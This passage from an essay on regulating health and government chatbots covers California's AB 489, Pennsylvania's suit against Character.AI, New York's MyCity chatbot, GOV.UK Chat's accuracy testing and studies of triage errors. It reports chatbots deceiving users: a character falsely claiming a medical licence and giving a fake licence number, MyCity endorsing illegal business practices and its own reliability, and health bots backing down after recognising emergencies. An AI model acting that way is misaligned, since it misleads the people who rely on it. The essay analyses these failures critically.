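California has a similar rule for AI in health care. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to companies that develop or deploy AI. Their AI's advertising and functions may not include words that falsely imply a health-care licence or imply that a licensed human is giving the advice. Each use counts as a separate violation, and the licensing boards can ask a court to stop it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489* (2025) traces such bans to worries about people who exploit others by "appropriating a trusted title".

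The law would stop the clinic from presenting its adviser as "Dr Ava", but not from calling it a health adviser. It doesn't set a standard of accuracy or cover a chatbot that sounds like a doctor without implying that it is one. Another California law requires clinics, with some exceptions, to label AI-written messages about a patient's health and explain how to reach a human. In December 2025 the Medical Board of California was planning a newsletter article and an enforcement code for the new law (*Legislative Analysis*, 2025). No public enforcement action seems to have followed yet.

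On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies under the state's older law on practising medicine. The case concerns "Emilie", a character that a user had created on the Character.AI app. The Hastings Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI* quotes the character's description: "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." According to a summary by the law firm Dechert, the state alleges that Emilie offered to carry out psychiatric assessments, claimed to have a Pennsylvania licence and gave a false licence number. By mid-April, users had interacted with the character more than 45,000 times.

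Character.AI replies that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer, so nobody could reasonably rely on them. This would be a good defence for a character playing a doctor in a story. It is much weaker if a user steps outside the story to ask whether the licence is real and the character says yes, because that answer contradicts the disclaimer just as the user is checking. The court has apparently not ruled yet. Texas is also investigating chatbots on the app that pose as mental health professionals, according to Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*.

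A New York bill would restrict the advice itself, barring chatbots from giving "substantive" advice that only a licensed professional could lawfully give, as Yolin explains in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*. It would cover businesses that own, operate or deploy a chatbot, but not outside developers that only license the technology to them. Dechert reports that the amended version allows penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and that telling users they are talking to a machine would be no defence. The state Senate passed the bill on 26 May 2026, but LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows it back in a Senate committee on 5 June, and it has not become law. Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee already restrict the use of AI to provide mental health care.

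The New York bill departs furthest from the design rule, because it would prohibit accurate as well as inaccurate advice. A clinic that had tested its adviser thoroughly would have no more freedom than one that had not tested it. The bill makes more sense if legislators doubt that anyone can test such advice well enough, or that companies would report the results honestly.

### Whether competition punishes restraint

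If only one company follows the design rule, it may lose customers to companies that don't. In the experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, people disliked the designs that reduced overreliance the most, and people may also prefer a chatbot that sounds sure. Carmakers that used "assist" in the names of their systems had to compete with one that used "Autopilot".

Suppose two health assistants have half a million users each. If one drops its unchecked citations and reassuring persona while the other keeps them, it loses 100,000 users to its rival. Each company therefore does better by keeping these features, whatever the other does. If a law makes both drop them, neither can win users by seeming sure, and each keeps its half million. A regulation can impose this change more evenly than a jury, which reaches one company at a time and only after somebody has been hurt.

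A common rule doesn't remove the penalty for restraint if users leave for something it doesn't cover, such as a foreign chatbot or a model they run themselves. Companies can also move to features the rule doesn't mention. California's law covers professional titles, but the experiments suggest that long, fluent conversations persuade people more. Restraint also isn't always a sacrifice for the company. Tesla stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January 2026, and Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) points out that this steered owners towards "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" at $99 a month.

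A rule that allows a feature once tests show that a model's answers are accurate enough to justify it also gives companies a reason to improve accuracy, which a flat ban does not. Small companies would find the testing harder to afford, though they could leave the feature out and offer a plainer product. The rule couldn't let companies choose their own tests, because they could pick questions that their models already answer well.

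## When a system is accurate enough to release

A company can test how accurate its system is, but it still has to decide what result is good enough. The Government Digital Service, which runs the British government's website GOV.UK, has been working on this decision since 2023. It was building a chatbot to answer questions about tax, benefits and visas, and it demanded more accuracy because the chatbot would carry the GOV.UK name, which people trust a great deal.

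### A chatbot under the government's name

GOV.UK Chat searches the website's guidance for relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer from them. The Government Digital Service tested the first version, which used an OpenAI model, with colleagues, then a dozen users, then 1,000 people invited to a private pilot. Nearly 70% of the 157 survey respondents found the answers useful. But in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), the Service concluded that the answers were not accurate enough for a site like GOV.UK. It also found that some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of errors because of the "credibility and duty of care" they associated with the brand.

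By November 2024 the team had identified three mistaken beliefs among users, which it described in *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024). Some users thought an answer could be wrong only if they had asked the question badly, some thought nothing from GOV.UK could be wrong, and some thought they would spot any mistake themselves.

The designers responded by making the chatbot look less official. They gave it an avatar, an emoji and the label "experimental", after users had told them that the site's crown logo made the tool seem trustworthy. Warnings on the start page and on a separate page hadn't worked well enough, so the designers replaced them with timed messages inside the chat, which users had to answer by choosing "I understand" or "tell me more". Just under 80% of research participants then understood that the chatbot could give inaccurate information. This was much higher than before,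 although a slight change to the question may explain part of the rise.

Meanwhile, the answers improved as the team switched to Anthropic's Claude models, refined the search and let the chatbot ask users to clarify ambiguous questions. In March 2026, the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* reported that accuracy had risen from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. The team added the chatbot to the government's app on 26 March without publicising it, and launched it officially on 14 May. Between those dates, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions, according to *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reports that the app had 563,000 registered users around that time.

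### What the other 10% contained

Subject experts and automated tools assessed the answers, calling one accurate only if it met all the standards for content published on GOV.UK. The team says the inaccurate answers often addressed only part of the question, so the chatbot presumably stated falsehoods less than 10% of the time. The team didn't publish separate figures for false and incomplete answers, although *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists factual accuracy and completeness as separate criteria.

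An incomplete answer can mislead people as badly as a false one. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), tested the chatbot on common tax questions in May. It explained well that £5,000 of bank interest alone doesn't require someone to file a tax return, but that other factors might. But when asked about giving a house to a sister, it said no capital gains tax would arise. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a disposal at market value, so the giver may owe tax even though nobody paid for the house.

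The group also asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay the winter fuel payment, a government grant towards heating. The chatbot began with an unqualified "No". That is correct if the pension is the person's only income, but the limit is £35,000 of total taxable income, so another £3,000 of taxable income would reverse the answer. The chatbot then suggested checking the limit and linked to the right guidance, but anyone who read only the first sentence would miss this.

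The group concluded that accuracy on tax was below 90%, but it gave no figure and its sample was much smaller than the government's. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) adds that the chatbot doesn't use the tax authority's manuals, so it may be unable to answer some detailed questions.

A rough calculation shows why the missing breakdown matters. The chatbot answers about 88% of the questions within its scope. If it answered the same share of the 15,000 early questions, and 10% of those answers were inaccurate, it gave about 1,300 inaccurate answers in seven weeks. If one in ten of those was as bad as the one about the house, the government gave about 130 seriously wrong answers, or about 13 if it was one in a hundred.

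*GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the Government Digital Service's terms of use for the chatbot, states that users are responsible for checking its answers. Checking is easier than in many products because every answer links to the pages behind it. But many people use the chatbot because they find 80,000 pages of guidance hard to navigate. Someone who doesn't know that a gift can be taxable has little reason to doubt a clear answer that it isn't. If she doesn't pay the tax, she may face a penalty. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group advises users to take screenshots of the chatbot's answers.

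Whether 90% accuracy meets the duty the brand creates depends on what the user asks. It is probably enough for finding the right form, where a mistake wastes a few minutes, but probably not for tax on a house, especially if the errors there are as serious as the group's example. In 2024 the team compared the answers with the standard required for GOV.UK, but in 2026 it described 90% as "in line with industry benchmarks". Although matching other chatbots would satisfy a flat duty, under the scaling claim the better comparison is with GOV.UK's own pages, because their reputation leads users to believe the chatbot.

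The government can reply that it has invited less trust in the chatbot than in those pages. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) still calls the tool experimental and tells people to double-check its answers. But the launch announcement said the tool helps users find and understand "trusted information", and one warning can't do much to reduce people's trust in the GOV.UK name, which they have relied on for over a decade.

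### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City left its chatbot online after learning that it told businesses they could break the law. The city launched it in October 2023 to help business owners follow local rules, and promised them "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages. In March 2024, journalists at The Markup and THE CITY found that it told businesses they could take workers' tips and refuse cash payments. It also said landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All of this is illegal, with rare exceptions for landlords who refuse vouchers.

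Kevin Kim, the official responsible for small business services, told a panel that month that the chatbot had "garnered trust". According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024), he mentioned Air Canada's chatbot and said such a thing "can't happen to government".

Associated Press' *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reports that Mayor Eric Adams admitted the chatbot's answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept it online. The city posted a more prominent notice calling the chatbot a beta product and telling people not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether people could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes. Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called the city's approach "reckless and irresponsible" (NYU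 Tandon's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*).

The city later improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost about half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) confirms that by 4 February, 22 months after the errors became public, the city had taken the chatbot down and posted a message that its "beta test has ended".

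Journalists look for questions that will expose faults, so their findings don't give an error rate, and MyCity may have been no less accurate than the early versions of GOV.UK Chat. But the British team kept its chatbot in trials with limited numbers of people while it worked on the answers, whereas New York left its chatbot on an official website and changed the notice. Adams had a point that software improves through real use, but testing the chatbot on the public meant that a shopkeeper who followed its advice on tips would have broken the law.

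### Releasing a system once it beats the alternative

There is a good argument against waiting for very high accuracy. Some people who can't use GOV.UK Chat will ask a commercial chatbot or believe the AI summary above their search results instead of reading the official guidance. On this view, a government or company may release a system once it does better than whatever its users would otherwise rely on, and holding it back any longer leaves them worse off.

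Those alternatives can be poor. Broome (2026), in *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT*, gives an example from Britain's Department for Business and Trade. When someone asks Google what it costs to set up a charity, the AI overview gives a fee of £13 online or £40 by post. The department corrects this to the fee for incorporating a company, £100 online or £124 by post.

One bad summary doesn't show that GOV.UK Chat is better on the whole, and the published comparisons are limited. In 2024 the team said it had not directly compared the chatbot with searching the site. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record from October 2025, reports that the chatbot was faster and easier to use than browsing GOV.UK and "comparable" to its search engine. That describes convenience, but this standard requires comparing how often people end up with the right answer. In March 2026 the team made a more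 relevant claim, that the chatbot scores higher than widely used AI assistants on government questions, but it gave no figures. None of these comparisons covers the government's telephone helplines, although the chatbot is partly meant to reduce calls to them.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a better comparison, from health. The researchers gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned some to use one of three language models and told the rest to use whatever they normally would, mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

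When given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and people using their normal methods had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming one. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do, with 43% of all answers correct. On this evidence, the chatbots were no better than people's normal methods.

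Much of the problem lay in the conversations. The researchers read 30 of them closely, and in 16 the person's first message left out important information. Even when a model's reply included the right condition, people often left it out of their answers. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain to a model in very similar words. One got advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

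The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and the participants were imagining an illness, so people using today's chatbots for their own symptoms might do better. But neither the models' scores on medical exam questions nor tests with simulated patients predicted well how real people would do, so a company that wants to claim that even a newer system beats the alternative still has to test it with people.

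Comparing a chatbot with a perfect adviser would be unfair too. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* notes that even trained nurses may misjudge the urgency of a substantial minority of cases. But Sumant Ranji, who directs a centre for diagnostic research in San Francisco, thinks clinicians still do better in real situations (*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*).

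The alternative also depends on who uses the system, and its name affects who does. Suppose a web search gives people the wrong answer 15% of the time, a helpline 4% and a new chatbot 10%. If 80 of the chatbot's 100 users would otherwise have searched the web and 20 would have phoned the helpline, about 13 would have got a wrong answer without the chatbot, compared with 10 who get one from it. If its name instead attracts 80 people who would have phoned and 20 who would have searched, only about six would have got a wrong answer without it, so the chatbot makes things worse. A trusted name is more likely to draw people away from good sources. The clinic's adviser replaces some calls to the clinic's nurses, while the text box mostly replaces other websites. So even if a system only has to beat the alternative, the clinic's will often need to be more accurate.

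### Tests on missed emergencies

A health chatbot can do the most harm by telling someone who needs an ambulance to wait, an error researchers call under-triage. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's health product soon after its launch in January. They wrote 60 cases and gave the chatbot 16 versions of each, varying details such as the patient's race and whether relatives had played down the symptoms.

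Four of the cases were clear emergencies, and in 33 of the 64 responses to them (52%) ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital at once. The four cases covered only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an additional test on stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies, the chatbot missed none in 128 responses. The 52% therefore does not apply to emergencies in general, but it does suggest that the chatbot had trouble when the danger depended on how an illness was likely to develop.

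Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, object that the test resembled an exam, because the chatbot had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions. They gave the same four emergencies to six other models. Under-triage was 17% with the original format, 50% when the models answered a more natural message in their own words, and 21% when they answered that message with a letter. All the errors in the free answers were recommendations to get care the same day, which is much less dangerous than waiting two days. Many of the free answers also included advice on what to check or report, and on what would make the case more urgent.

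The researchers couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, so they haven't shown that it is safe. They did find that a test's format can change the result by a factor of three, so a company should test its product in the form people will use. A real chatbot can ask questions, but it may not ask them when it should. In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) gave 11 models partial descriptions of symptoms. When the right response was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of the models' answers did so as the main step, even with an instruction to be safe. The models were also told to be brief, which may have discouraged questions.

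A clinic can't count on the model's stated confidence to catch such errors by showing which cases to send to a nurse. When 15 chatbots assessed psychiatric emergencies, they missed 23 and reported high confidence in every one of those wrong answers (*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026)). They reported high confidence in nearly 96% of all their answers, so the ratings carried almost no information.

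### Deciding in advance what counts as good enough

Just as the clinic needed a separate error limit for drug questions, a government chatbot needs a separate accuracy threshold for each subject. Suppose 70 of every 100 questions are about driving and 30 are about tax. If the chatbot answers 96% of the driving questions and 76% of the tax questions correctly, its overall accuracy is 90%. Tax needs the stricter threshold because mistakes about it tend to cost more, but the chatbot is less accurate on tax. GOV.UK Chat already sorts questions by type before answering them. The team could use a similar step to send people with capital gains questions straight to the guidance until the chatbot passes a test on that subject.

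Severe errors need their own limit because they are too rare to affect an average much. *Large language models for late-life depression* counts major safety errors separately. It found that ChatGPT recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in nine of 90 responses, and that two of those nine errors were severe. A clinic could accept a few of the milder errors and almost none of the severe ones.

Showing that severe errors are rare takes a lot of testing. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent answers is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. A clinic that wants to be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is dangerously wrong therefore needs about 3,000 test answers without a dangerous error. After 90 flawless answers, the rate could still be over 3%. Testers can save effort by concentrating on subjects where dangerous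 errors are possible, such as drug interactions.

A staged release limits the harm from faults that the tests miss. Simulated users are useful at an early stage. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes health chatbots in South Africa, Kenya and India that recognised emergencies in simulated conversations and then backed down. User satisfaction scores would have rewarded this behaviour. The developers fixed the faults before releasing the revised safety features or expanding the services. Since simulations can miss the mistakes that real people make, the next stage should be a trial with volunteers, followed by a quiet release like the one in the GOV.UK app.

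Each stage needs an end date and a result that would stop the release, chosen before anyone sees the figures. Otherwise "beta" can become a permanent excuse, as it nearly did in New York, where the beta test ran for more than two years.

A system needs a new accuracy test whenever its model, instructions or sources change. A change in presentation requires a new test of users, even if the answers stay the same. When the British team moved its chatbot from the web to the app, it condensed three introductory messages about the technology and its errors into one, removed the avatar from the chat and applied the new GOV.UK branding. *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) reports that a reminder to check answers still appears on one of three welcome screens, and that users found the chatbot more capable than they had expected. It gives no new figure to compare with the earlier 80% who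 understood that answers could be wrong.

The team could measure the effect by showing volunteers the same mixture of right and wrong answers in the old and new designs, then correcting the errors afterwards. Suppose people accept 40% of the wrong answers in the old design and 60% in the new. At 90% accuracy, the number of people misled rises from 40 to 60 per 1,000 answers. To get back to 40, the team would have to raise accuracy to about 93.3% or restore some of the old warnings. The team planned to start testing ways to bring the chatbot to the GOV.UK website later in 2026. It would appear there beside the official guidance, so users would have even more reason to assume that someone has checked its answers.
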